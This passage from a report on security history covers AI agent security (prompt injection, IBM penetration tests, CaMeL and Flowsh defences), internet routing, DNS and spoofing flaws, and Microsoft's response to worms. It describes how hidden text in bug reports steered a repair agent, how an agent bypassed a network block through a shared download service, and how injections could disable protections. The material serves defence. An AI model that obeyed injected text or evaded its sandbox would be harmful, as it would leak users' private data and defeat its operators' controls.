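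Fixed rules of this kind can keep an agent away from an unapproved address, but "not from oversharing with an approved one", which is the problem with the supplier. The researchers therefore add a second check based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is sending what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. Sharing medical details may be appropriate in a health app but violate privacy in a restaurant booking.

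This second check requires interpreting the situation, which brings back some of the uncertainty the sidecar was meant to remove. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get a bad request approved by manipulating the context an agent supplies. The sidecar also cannot control data that has left the company. Their design is a proposal for others to develop, and they report no tests of it.

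### IBM's penetration tests

Commercial products go through formal security reviews, so one might expect them to do better than open-source assistants. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report on two proprietary agents that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. (A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in.)

The first agent diagnosed and repaired bugs that people reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its developers relied on three protections, and the testers got past all of them:

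- **User approval.** The agent worked only on reports that a user had selected, and the developers regarded the user as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a report could contain text that was invisible on the page and that the agent would still read.
- **A list of permitted commands.** Some harmless-looking commands on the list could start other programs.
- **The company's existing cloud security.** Its monitoring looked for trouble from outside addresses. It did not flag the agent, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

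From the agent's machine, the testers could also reach stored copies of other customers' code.

The second product was designed to let customers build their own chatbots and run code on the company's servers. But the servers did not limit outgoing connections, and they kept data from earlier sessions, which another customer might have been able to read.

To see whether agents had become more secure since then, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the design of OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 rather than retesting the two products, reasoning that commercial agents often borrow from it. OpenClaw had gained many protections, including lists of approved contacts and sandboxes for some tools. But its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, so a successful injection could in theory switch the protections off. The rules had also become so complicated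 that users could easily set them wrongly. The review is useful evidence about OpenClaw, but it doesn't show whether commercial products have improved.

### How much would known practice prevent?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the best case for established security methods, arguing that developers should treat the model as untrusted and have a separate, predictable program check every action against a written policy. The researchers examined eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and each involved a breach of at least one long-established security principle.

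In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for downloading software could make requests on their behalf. The researchers use this case to answer the objection that a capable agent will find a way out of any boundary. They argue that it shows this boundary was incomplete, not that boundaries can't work. That is a fair reading of the case, but finding every indirect path in a large system is very difficult, as AT&T learned with its second internet link in 1988.

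Their analysis also gives some support to doubts that boundaries are enough. By the paper's count, six of the eleven attacks involved excessive permissions, and all eleven involved information flowing somewhere it should not. To prevent that, someone has to define what counts as sensitive for each task, and the researchers admit that formal policy languages can't express such ideas well. They list reliably translating a user's request into a policy as an unsolved problem.

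*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that no system can truly verify that an agent is doing what its user intended, because intent has no formal definition. In its example, a user's agent tries to rent a flat. The letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor stops the transaction. The data stays safe, but nobody has asked the user whether the flat was worth sharing it, and the user may already have paid a deposit.

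David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

So far the evidence mostly supports using established security practices. IBM's testers succeeded by exploiting excessive privileges, weak isolation and misplaced trust, which security engineers have known how to reduce for decades. But fixing these problems would not help with the supplier's message, and failures of that kind will become a larger share of the total as companies correct the older mistakes.

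### Separating what an agent reads from what it does

Some newer designs accept that a model will sometimes believe what it reads, and limit what can follow. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It would handle the supplier's message like this:

1. A planning model receives the owner's request but never sees the supplier's message. It writes a short program: fetch the message, find the proposed dates, check the calendar, reply with a free time.
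2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the dates.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the data against a policy, such as one that limits who may receive private information.

The supplier's extra sentence can't add a step to the program, but it could still corrupt the dates the second model returns, so the last check matters.

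The protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one CaMeL agent gave work to another. The first agent included untrusted text in its request, and the second treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Berkeley's software had much the same flaw, because it accepted commands based on the machine they seemed to come from. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the remedy. The agents became less useful, but only modestly so with the strongest models.

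The loss is much larger when an agent can't plan its work in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the leading test of such defences, require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Each one includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because its plan couldn't include steps that became necessary later. Two of the filters blocked nearly everything because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from harmful ones. One of the main comparisons used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a better planner would probably lose less.

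### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow control is more flexible because the agent can change its plan as it goes. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply it to agents that run commands on a computer. Their software gives everything the agent reads two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both may read the result:

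readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the tests, the agent could send data out if everything it had read was trusted, or if the recipient was permitted to read the data. Otherwise, the software blocked the request or asked a person.

Under this rule, the shop owner's agent could send the calendar to anyone the owner named, as long as it had not opened the supplier's message. Once it had, its context would be untrusted, and because the supplier is not a permitted reader of the calendar, the software would stop the agent from attaching it. The software would also stop the reply about Thursday, because the free hour comes from the calendar too.

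Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with nobody available to approve anything. They also ran attacks under a worst-case assumption, in which the attacker controls everything the model does after it reads the injected text. The results therefore measure the boundary alone:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that permits everything | 94.1% | 100% |
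| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% |

The standard sandbox stopped 36 of 39 attacks even though the attacker controlled the model. Because this sandbox resembles those already in use, the result is good evidence for current practice. Flowsh stopped every attack and completed more tasks than the strict sandbox, but fewer than the standard one.

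Flowsh did much better with a perfect approver, completing 88.2 per cent of the tasks and requesting approval about 1.2 times per completed task. The most permissive sandbox needed 6.7 requests for the same assurance. Real approvers are far from perfect, but they might pay more attention to one request than to seven. Flowsh also made tasks take 17 to 34 per cent longer.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs in which the data was either entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and private data. Answering the supplier involves both, as does much of what people want an email assistant to do.

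### The firewall's bargain again

The agents that IBM and Pirch's team tested involve much the same tradeoff as a firewall. Their developers guarded the edge and left users, tools and internal services largely unprotected from one another. This approach also has the same appeal as in 1994, because a company can install a sandbox or gateway today without waiting for a better model.

However, an agent is harder to repair internally than a company network. With enough staff, AT&T could have patched its vulnerable machines. No such patch exists for a model, so a boundary around an agent is less of an excuse for delaying repairs. Zero trust doesn't solve the problem either, because a misled agent still passes zero trust's identity and device checks.

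Designs like CaMeL and Flowsh protect what is inside the boundary, and it is encouraging that they arrived within a few years of the first agents. But companies tolerated weak security behind their firewalls for decades, and users of agents are already impatient with safeguards that slow them down. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval.

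For work that mixes strangers' messages with private data, the sensible arrangement for now is for the agent to draft the reply and its owner to send it. The owner then reads one finished message, which people seem to do more carefully than approving commands one at a time.

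## Why have known flaws in internet routing, naming and addressing taken decades to fix?

A company can install a firewall or a sandbox on its own. The internet's shared protocols are harder to repair, because a repair often does little good until other organisations make it too. Three weaknesses that engineers described between 1985 and 1990 still exist. Networks accept false routes from one another, computers accept forged answers when they look up a name, and senders can put a false address on their packets.

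### Routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which find paths to one another with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. BGP itself does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

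Engineers considered distrust between networks before BGP existed. In *Exterior Gateway Protocol (EGP)*, Eric Rosen (1982) proposed a forerunner of BGP that would let gateways "be mutually suspicious". It kept one network's failures from disrupting another's internal routing, but each gateway still relied on its neighbours' lists of the networks they could reach. Bellovin pointed out in his 1989 paper that a gateway could falsify its list.

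On 25 April 1997 a router at MAI, an American internet provider, received about 23,000 routes from a customer. Bono (1997) admitted to other operators in *7007 Explanation and Apology* that MAI had no filter on what this customer could announce. For reasons Bono could not explain, the router split the routes into smaller blocks and deleted the record of where they came from. The router, which had the network number 7007, then announced more than 73,000 routes as if MAI were the destination. Other networks preferred these routes because the blocks were smaller.

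MAI cut its connection to its carrier, Sprint, after 15 minutes and unplugged everything at 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say it could still see the routes, which confused MAI's staff because the router had no power. Sprint's own routers were still spreading the routes, and some remained elsewhere until about seven that evening.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route for 256 addresses that belonged to a YouTube block of 1,024. Its carrier, PCCW Global, passed the route to the rest of the world, which diverted YouTube's traffic. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* shows that the false route finished spreading within two minutes. After 80 minutes, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, which recovered some of the traffic, and then two blocks of 128, which few networks accepted. The diversion ended when PCCW withdrew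 the false route, two and a quarter hours after it appeared.

A simple filter at PCCW would have prevented Pakistan's hijack of YouTube. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* described the underlying problem as "transitive trust" and said that adding cryptography to BGP might overload routers' processors.

The repair that networks have since adopted is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose core standard dates from 2012. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) describes how it works:

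1. A regional registry, which hands out internet addresses, certifies who holds each block.
2. The holder signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce the block.
3. Other networks download the signed statements, verify them and pass the results to their routers.
4. The routers compare incoming announcements with these results and can reject any that conflict.

Many more networks sign their own routes than check the routes they receive. According to *Routing security in APAC* (2026), by the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, 60.3 per cent of routes in IPv4, the older and still most used version of the Internet Protocol, had valid signed statements in February 2026. But networks rejected invalid routes at only 26.6 per cent of the places from which APNIC tests the internet. Signing is easy and carries little risk, whereas an operator who rejects routes might cut off legitimate traffic.

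The low figure for checking makes the situation look slightly worse than it is. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. Kentik measures how far an invalid route spreads between networks, while APNIC's research arm uses online advertisements to test whether ordinary users' devices can reach a deliberately invalid destination.

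Signed origins are better at stopping accidents than attacks. An attacker can announce a false path that ends at the correct network and still pass the check, as APNIC Labs (2024) warned. An extension called BGPsec would protect the whole path, but it seems to cost too much to deploy. Under a simpler scheme, each network publishes a list of its authorised carriers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with such a list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier.

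### Naming

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses. A computer usually sends its query to a server called a resolver, which finds the answer and stores it for a while. In the original design, answers have no digital signature, so the resolver accepts the first reply that seems to match its query.

In 1990, Bellovin wrote a paper showing how an attacker could use DNS to break into computers. Some of Berkeley's programs decided whether to trust a connecting computer by looking up the name for its address. Whoever controls a block of addresses also controls that lookup, so an attacker could give their own machine a trusted machine's name. Bellovin credited Paul Mockapetris, the designer of DNS, with first noticing the weakness. The paper, *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* (Bellovin, 1995), was published five years after it was written,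 and Berkeley had added a partial defence by then.

Private warnings achieved little. Christoph Schuba, a student at Purdue University, described related forgeries in a 1992 thesis. Purdue sent it to CERT, several other response teams and vendors including Sun, and delayed publication for a year to allow time for fixes. When a security company announced much the same problems in April 1997, Gene Spafford of Purdue complained on Bugtraq that "we're still seeing it".

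In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a much faster way to forge answers. Each question from a resolver carried a number between 0 and 65,535, and a forger had to guess it before the genuine reply arrived. A forger who lost the race normally had to wait, often for hours, until the resolver forgot the genuine answer and asked again. Kaminsky's method removed the wait:

1. The attacker gets the resolver to look up a name that does not exist, such as a1.example.com.
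2. The attacker floods the resolver with forged replies, each with a different guess at the number.
3. Each reply also contains a false address for the server that answers for all of example.com.
4. If every guess is wrong, the attacker starts again with a2.example.com.

If 100 forged replies arrive in time on each attempt, the attacker needs about 655 attempts on average, which a program can make very quickly. An attacker who succeeds controls the whole domain for everyone who uses that resolver.

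Kaminsky told the main software makers privately, and they released patches together on 8 July 2008. The patches made resolvers vary the port number they sent queries from as well, which multiplied the combinations an attacker had to guess by tens of thousands. Each operator could install the patch without waiting for others, but the answers were still unsigned.

DNSSEC, whose current version dates from 2005, adds signatures to DNS records. The owner of example.com signs its records, .com publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the root publishes a fingerprint of .com's key. A resolver that checks this chain can reject a forged answer even if the attacker guesses every number correctly.

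APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts DNSSEC's validation rate at 36 per cent in 2025 and its secure delegation rate at 7 per cent. As CircleID explains, the validation rate is the share of users' queries that go through a resolver that checks signatures, and the secure delegation rate is the share of domains that have them. A query is protected only if both conditions are met, so if the two were unrelated, a random query for a random domain would be protected about 2.5 per cent of the time.

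### Source addresses

On 6 September 1996 somebody flooded Panix, a New York internet provider, with connection requests that carried false source addresses. The server reserved memory for each request while it waited for an acknowledgement that never came, and it soon had no room for real customers.

Panix's owner, Alexis Rosen, wrote in *Understanding and Defending Against SYN Attacks* that experts had known about this attack for over a decade, but two hacker magazines had recently published working code. CERT published *TCP SYN Flooding and IP Spoofing Attacks* (1996) 13 days after the flood against Panix. Cheswick had removed a chapter describing this kind of attack from his firewall book at the last minute because administrators had no effective defence.

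Panix could not filter the requests because the false addresses followed no pattern. *New Denial of Service Attack on Panix* (Vixie, 1996) explained that the filtering had to happen at the network where the packets started, since a provider knows which addresses it has given its customers. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) made this formal advice, usually called BCP 38. If a customer holds the 256 addresses that begin with 204.69.207, the provider's router forwards the customer's packets that carry those source addresses and drops the rest.

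The filter can break some services. Mobile IP, for example, let a travelling computer keep its home address, which made its packets look forged, so the protocol's designers had to find another way to send them. The filter also doesn't stop floods from genuine addresses, though it makes them easier to trace.

In October 1996 Dima Volodin objected on the same mailing list that relying on filters meant "putting your security in someone other's hands". Volodin wanted servers to store nothing until the caller proved genuine, and suggested something like a signed ticket. Operating systems soon adopted similar defences, which helped against floods like the one that hit Panix. But an attacker can also put the victim's address on small requests to other people's servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. In 2018 attackers sent GitHub 1.35 terabits of data a second this way.

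Estimates of how many networks now filter out forged packets vary widely. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* relies on volunteers who run a test program. In what appear to be its results for IPv4 networks tested directly, 575 of 777 (74 per cent) blocked forged packets. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft that combines such tests with remote measurements, found in January 2026 that only 11.0 per cent of 2,648 IPv4 networks filtered consistently.

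Both methods are biased. One of the remote measurements can detect a network that lets forged packets out but gets no response from a network that filters, which lowers the estimated share of networks that filter. People who volunteer for a security test may use better-run networks, which would raise CAIDA's estimate. The true share is probably between the two figures, but it isn't clear whether it is above or below half. There is little sign of recent improvement. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found a rising share of networks carrying packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

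| Weakness | First warning | Costly event | Technical fix | Majority use | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False routes | 1989 | 1997 and 2008 | 2012 | Signing in 2024; checking not yet | 60% of IPv4 routes signed, 27% of test points reject invalid ones (February 2026) |
| Forged names | 1990 | 2008, when operators had to patch urgently | 2005 | Not yet | 36% of queries checked, 7% of domains signed (2025) |
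| False source addresses | 1985 | 1996 | 2000 | Unclear | Between 11% and 74% of tested IPv4 networks filter (2026) |

### Why it rarely pays to go first

Suppose there are 100 networks. Each loses 20 a year to floods with forged addresses, and each is the source of one hundredth of them. Filtering costs a network 10 a year and stops the floods that start there, which saves every network 0.2. Compared with a world where nobody filters, the results are:

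| Networks that filter | Result for a network that filters | Result for one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.8 | +0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | +10 |
| 99 | +9.8 | +19.8 |
| 100 | +10 | No such network |

Everyone is better off by 10 if they all filter. But however many others already do, a network that starts filtering pays 10 and saves itself only 0.2. If b is the total benefit to everyone when one network filters, c is the cost and N is the number of networks, filtering is good for the group when b > c but pays for the network itself only when:

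b / N > c

The example is generous, because a filter on outgoing packets mostly protects other people.

Signing a route or a domain has a different payoff, since a signature protects the signer once enough others check it. If V is what a network would save if everyone checked, C is the cost of signing and s is the share who check, signing pays when:

s × V > C

Suppose signing costs a network 10 and is worth 40 if all other networks check signatures. The network should then wait to sign until a quarter of the others check. Checking is similarly worthwhile only once enough networks sign, so both can stay near zero for years.

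This difference helps to explain why routing security has improved faster than the filtering of source addresses. A few very large carriers handle much of the internet's traffic, and when they started to reject invalid routes, signing became more worthwhile for everyone. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that all but one of the largest carriers were rejecting invalid routes by April 2024. On 1 May, the share of IPv4 routes with signed statements passed 50 per cent. By then, 70.3 per cent of the traffic Kentik measured was going to signed routes, because big content companies had signed early. Filtering source addresses doesn't gain momentum in this way, because a network that filters still saves little even when others filter too.

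Incentives alone can't explain the delay. A network can also drop packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside the network. This protects the network itself, so self-interest should be enough reason to do it. Yet Wang and colleagues found that only 3.9 per cent of IPv4 networks did this consistently, and two-thirds showed no sign of doing it. Some operators may not know about the problem, and others may lack the staff or worry about breaking something.

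### Authority

Nobody can order every network on the internet to change, but an authority can make a large difference within one country, as China shows. In April 2026 only 4 per cent of China's routes had signed statements. By July 81 per cent did, because the national registry had published them for the country's main providers, according to Kentik. A single signed file for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a count by the carrier Hurricane Electric that put worldwide coverage at 67.43 per cent on 29 June.

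Progress in North America depends more on persuasion. The region's registry, ARIN, fears lawsuits, so it requires networks to accept a lengthy agreement before they use its signed data. Some refuse, so slightly fewer networks reject false routes to addresses that ARIN manages. Gorman (2026) reports in *Routing Security Update* that about 15 per cent of the organisations registered for ARIN's RPKI services have never signed a route.

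An authority can also delay fixes. Setting up DNSSEC usually involves manual steps at different companies. Several country domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated these steps, but operators of generic domains need approval from ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, before they can do the same. Generic domains include .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42 per cent of the world's total. ICANN's advisers wanted clearer rules first, and engineers have now published them.

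### Repairs that cause outages

An operator who makes a mistake while repairing a weakness can take their own service offline immediately, and everyone will know they caused it, whereas leaving the weakness alone might lead to an attack some day. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack made a mistake while introducing DNSSEC, and some users could not reach it for up to a day. North Korea cut off its own small internet by making a mistake in a signed route statement.

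Attackers can also misuse the fix. In January 2024, an attacker used the password "ripeadmin" to get into Orange España's account at its registry and changed the company's signed statements so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Other networks rejected those routes, as they should, and one route fell to less than 20 per cent of its normal reach. Madory and Snijders point out that the attack could only work because so many networks now check routes against signed statements.

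The new DNSSEC rules are meant to limit the damage from mistakes. A registry should test a change before applying it and refuse one that would break the domain. For a few days after a change, resolvers should keep the new record for only 5 to 15 minutes, so that the owner can quickly undo a mistake. APNIC thinks the fear of a long outage has kept cautious operators from using DNSSEC.

### Failures people could live with

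YouTube was back within hours, and most of the MAI routes were gone by the evening. Operators could also install partial remedies on their own, such as the 2008 DNS patches. Web encryption reduced the danger further. If a forged DNS answer sends someone to a false copy of their bank's website, the browser will normally warn them, because the copy lacks a valid certificate. Skipping DNSSEC has therefore been a fairly reasonable decision for many website owners.

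These remedies still depend on the layers underneath. A company that issues certificates usually contacts a domain over the internet to check that the applicant controls it, so an attacker who diverts that traffic can pass the check. Thieves did this to the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap in February 2022 and stole about $1.9 million.

### How web encryption spread

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, was also slow to spread. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but at the end of 2015 Firefox users loaded only about 40 per cent of pages over it. The share reached half in January 2017 and about 80 per cent by 2020.

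Several organisations made it more worthwhile for website owners to encrypt their pages. In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would rank encrypted pages slightly higher. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began offering the public free certificates, along with software that installed and renewed them automatically. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

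Unlike DNSSEC and RPKI, HTTPS also benefited a website's visitors as soon as its owner switched it on, whatever other websites did, because every major browser already supported it. A handful of browser makers could then penalise sites that didn't use it. DNSSEC has no similar source of pressure, since ordinary users can't see whether a domain is signed. Automation could make DNSSEC easier to deploy, as Let's Encrypt did for HTTPS, but someone would still have to give domain owners a reason to adopt it.

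### The protocols that agents use

AI agents now have their own shared protocols, and security is often optional in them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an agent use outside tools through a server. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was calling. Anthropic added one in March 2025, but it was still optional in the November 2025 version. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 revealed their list of tools without requiring credentials.

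Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies pass work to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its abilities and how to log in. Since July 2025, publishers have been able to sign their cards so that others can detect forgeries, but signing is optional.

In a third scheme, Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request the agent sends to a website, so the website can verify who is responsible. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has been drafting the standard since 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Such signatures would have helped the government websites that received attack attempts in 2026 and could not tell whose agents had sent them. However, an agent that is evading its operator's controls may not sign anything, so a website benefits most if it can turn unsigned agents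 away. That isn't practical until most legitimate agents sign, and their operators have little reason to sign until websites require it. Signatures also don't prevent prompt injection, because they identify only the sender.

These protocols are easier to change than BGP was. MCP's maintainers revised its authorisation rules three times in 2025, and a few companies make the most popular programs that use it. But people are quickly building on the protocols as they are. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, when it handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation.

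The companies best placed to require security are those in the position browser makers held. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could have their assistants warn users about MCP servers that lack authorisation, and later refuse to connect to them. Cloud companies that host agents could require signed cards. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, could block unsigned agents by default, though critics don't want one company to decide whose agents may use the web. NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. It can't compel private companies to follow its advice, but federal agencies could require secure settings in the agents they buy.

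Any of these companies would annoy some customers by doing this, because tools that work today would stop working. Network operators give much the same reason for not rejecting invalid routes. The disruption will be smallest while there are thousands of servers to fix rather than millions.

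## What made software makers take responsibility for insecure products?

By 2001 most personal computers ran Windows, so Microsoft could protect most of the people online by changing its product, whereas no single company could repair the internet's routing or naming. Microsoft did change, after worms had embarrassed it in front of its customers. The law changed far more slowly, and the EU's new rules on liability for defective software cover only products sold after 9 December 2026.

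### Why insecure software sold

In December 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson presented a paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, arguing that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology.

The software market favours whichever product gets ahead early, because software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and switching to a rival is expensive. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for a company to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A platform like Windows also needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most programs ran with an administrator's privileges, so the controls often made no difference.

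Buyers also could not tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson explained the effect with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price drops to $1,000. A vendor that pays for security its customers can't see has much the same problem as the owner of a good car. Independent testing ought to help, but under the Common Criteria, an international testing scheme, the vendor chooses and pays the tester, and so has a reason to pick a lenient one.

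Finally, the people who could prevent a loss were often not the ones who suffered it. When a customer of an American bank disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and had more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security. This is Anderson's best evidence, because it compares countries with similar machines and different rules. Like British bank customers, software buyers bore losses that someone else could have prevented. Schneier on Security's *Computer Security and Liability* (2004) argued that the owner of a network still paid the whole cost of a break-in.

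### Three worms

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's IIS web server for which the company had released a patch 23 days earlier.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the worm by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. From 24 July they checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether anyone had patched them. Despite heavy news coverage, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in the last week of July. The patched share jumped from 32 to 64 per cent after the worm began spreading again on 1 August.

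People switched off many of the infected computers when they went home in the evening. Real web servers run all night, so the researchers suspected that these were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. It is hard to blame people for not patching a program they don't know they have. The groups of addresses with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft itself.

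| Worm | Patch released | Outbreak | Computers infected | Doubling time at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | More than 100,000 in the first week | About 9 minutes |

The Blaster figure is probably much too low. It comes from network monitors that covered only part of the internet, whereas Microsoft reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. Blaster's author copied code from an exploit that a researcher had published 16 days before the outbreak. The worm also tried to knock out the website where people downloaded Microsoft's patches.

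### Why nobody could stop Slammer in time

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. The whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and an infected computer did not have to wait for a reply before sending the next one. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, each infected machine at first sent about 4,000 packets a second to random addresses. The internet has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them led to a vulnerable computer. One infected machine therefore found new victims at a rate of:

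4,000 × 75,000 / 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.07 per second

That is one victim every 14 seconds or so. Since each victim starts searching too, the total doubles about every 10 seconds (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.07). The measured time was slightly shorter, at 8.5 seconds, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings:

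16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

The real worm was slower than this because it clogged the networks it spread through. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, puts the period of steady doubling at roughly the first 40 seconds. Even so, Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

An expert who recognised Slammer when it had reached 1 per cent of its victims would have had less than a minute before the worm, at full speed, reached the rest. Many sites blocked its packets within an hour, which was quick for half past five on a Saturday morning, London time. Blocking them was unusually easy because the worm used a port that little else needed. The filters relieved the congestion, but by then Slammer had infected almost every computer it could. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, had taken about 11 hours to do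 the same, so people had time to wake up and read their email.

Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic led airlines to cancel flights, disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Only defences already in place, such as a patch, a closed port or better code, could have stopped it. The patch had been available for six months, but many customers had not installed it. The vendor decided how the software was written and which ports it opened by default.

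### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's security programme began before Slammer. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that the Windows division reviewed its security work and held conference calls with its main customers in the autumn of 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms. That December, Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates.

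On 15 January 2002 Gates emailed all full-time staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was Microsoft's highest priority. When developers had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the whole memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and suspected a publicity exercise.

Microsoft then stopped developing its next server version of Windows, along with updates to two existing versions, for 10 to 12 weeks while developers searched the code for vulnerabilities (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*). It later turned this emergency review into a permanent procedure, which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Developers work out in advance how someone might attack a product, scan the code with automated tools and feed the program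 malformed input to see what breaks. A separate security team reviews the product before release. Features that few people need are off by default, which addresses the problem of office workers running a web server without knowing it.

In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on one fixed day a month so that administrators could plan for them. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update with an improved firewall that was on by default, so even users who did not know what a firewall was had one.

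### Harm, customers, competition or regulation?

The worms hurt Microsoft's customers much more than they hurt Microsoft. Anderson's argument implies that this harm would move the company only once it threatened sales, which it did by September 2001. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) reports that Gartner advised businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look immediately at alternatives to Microsoft's web server, IIS, noting that patches for it arrived "almost weekly". Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Gates's memo also gave a commercial reason to act. Microsoft was betting on .NET, a new set of web services, and people would not use it if they did not trust it.

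Thurrott gives a slightly different account, in which the programme grew out of an executive's embarrassment over a serious flaw found in Windows XP in late 2001. Both accounts may be right, since XP was the product Microsoft most wanted people to buy.

Pressure from government came mostly after the memo. In March 2002 the US Air Force's chief information officer, John Gilligan, said he had told Microsoft to improve its security dramatically or risk losing the Air Force as a customer (Acohido (2002), in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*). Gilligan can't have prompted a memo written in January, but the risk of losing such a customer gave Microsoft a good reason to keep its promise. The Air Force stayed, and later put about 525,000 computers under one Microsoft agreement. Gilligan called security the major reason for the deal (Lopez, in *New agreement will strengthen network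 security*).

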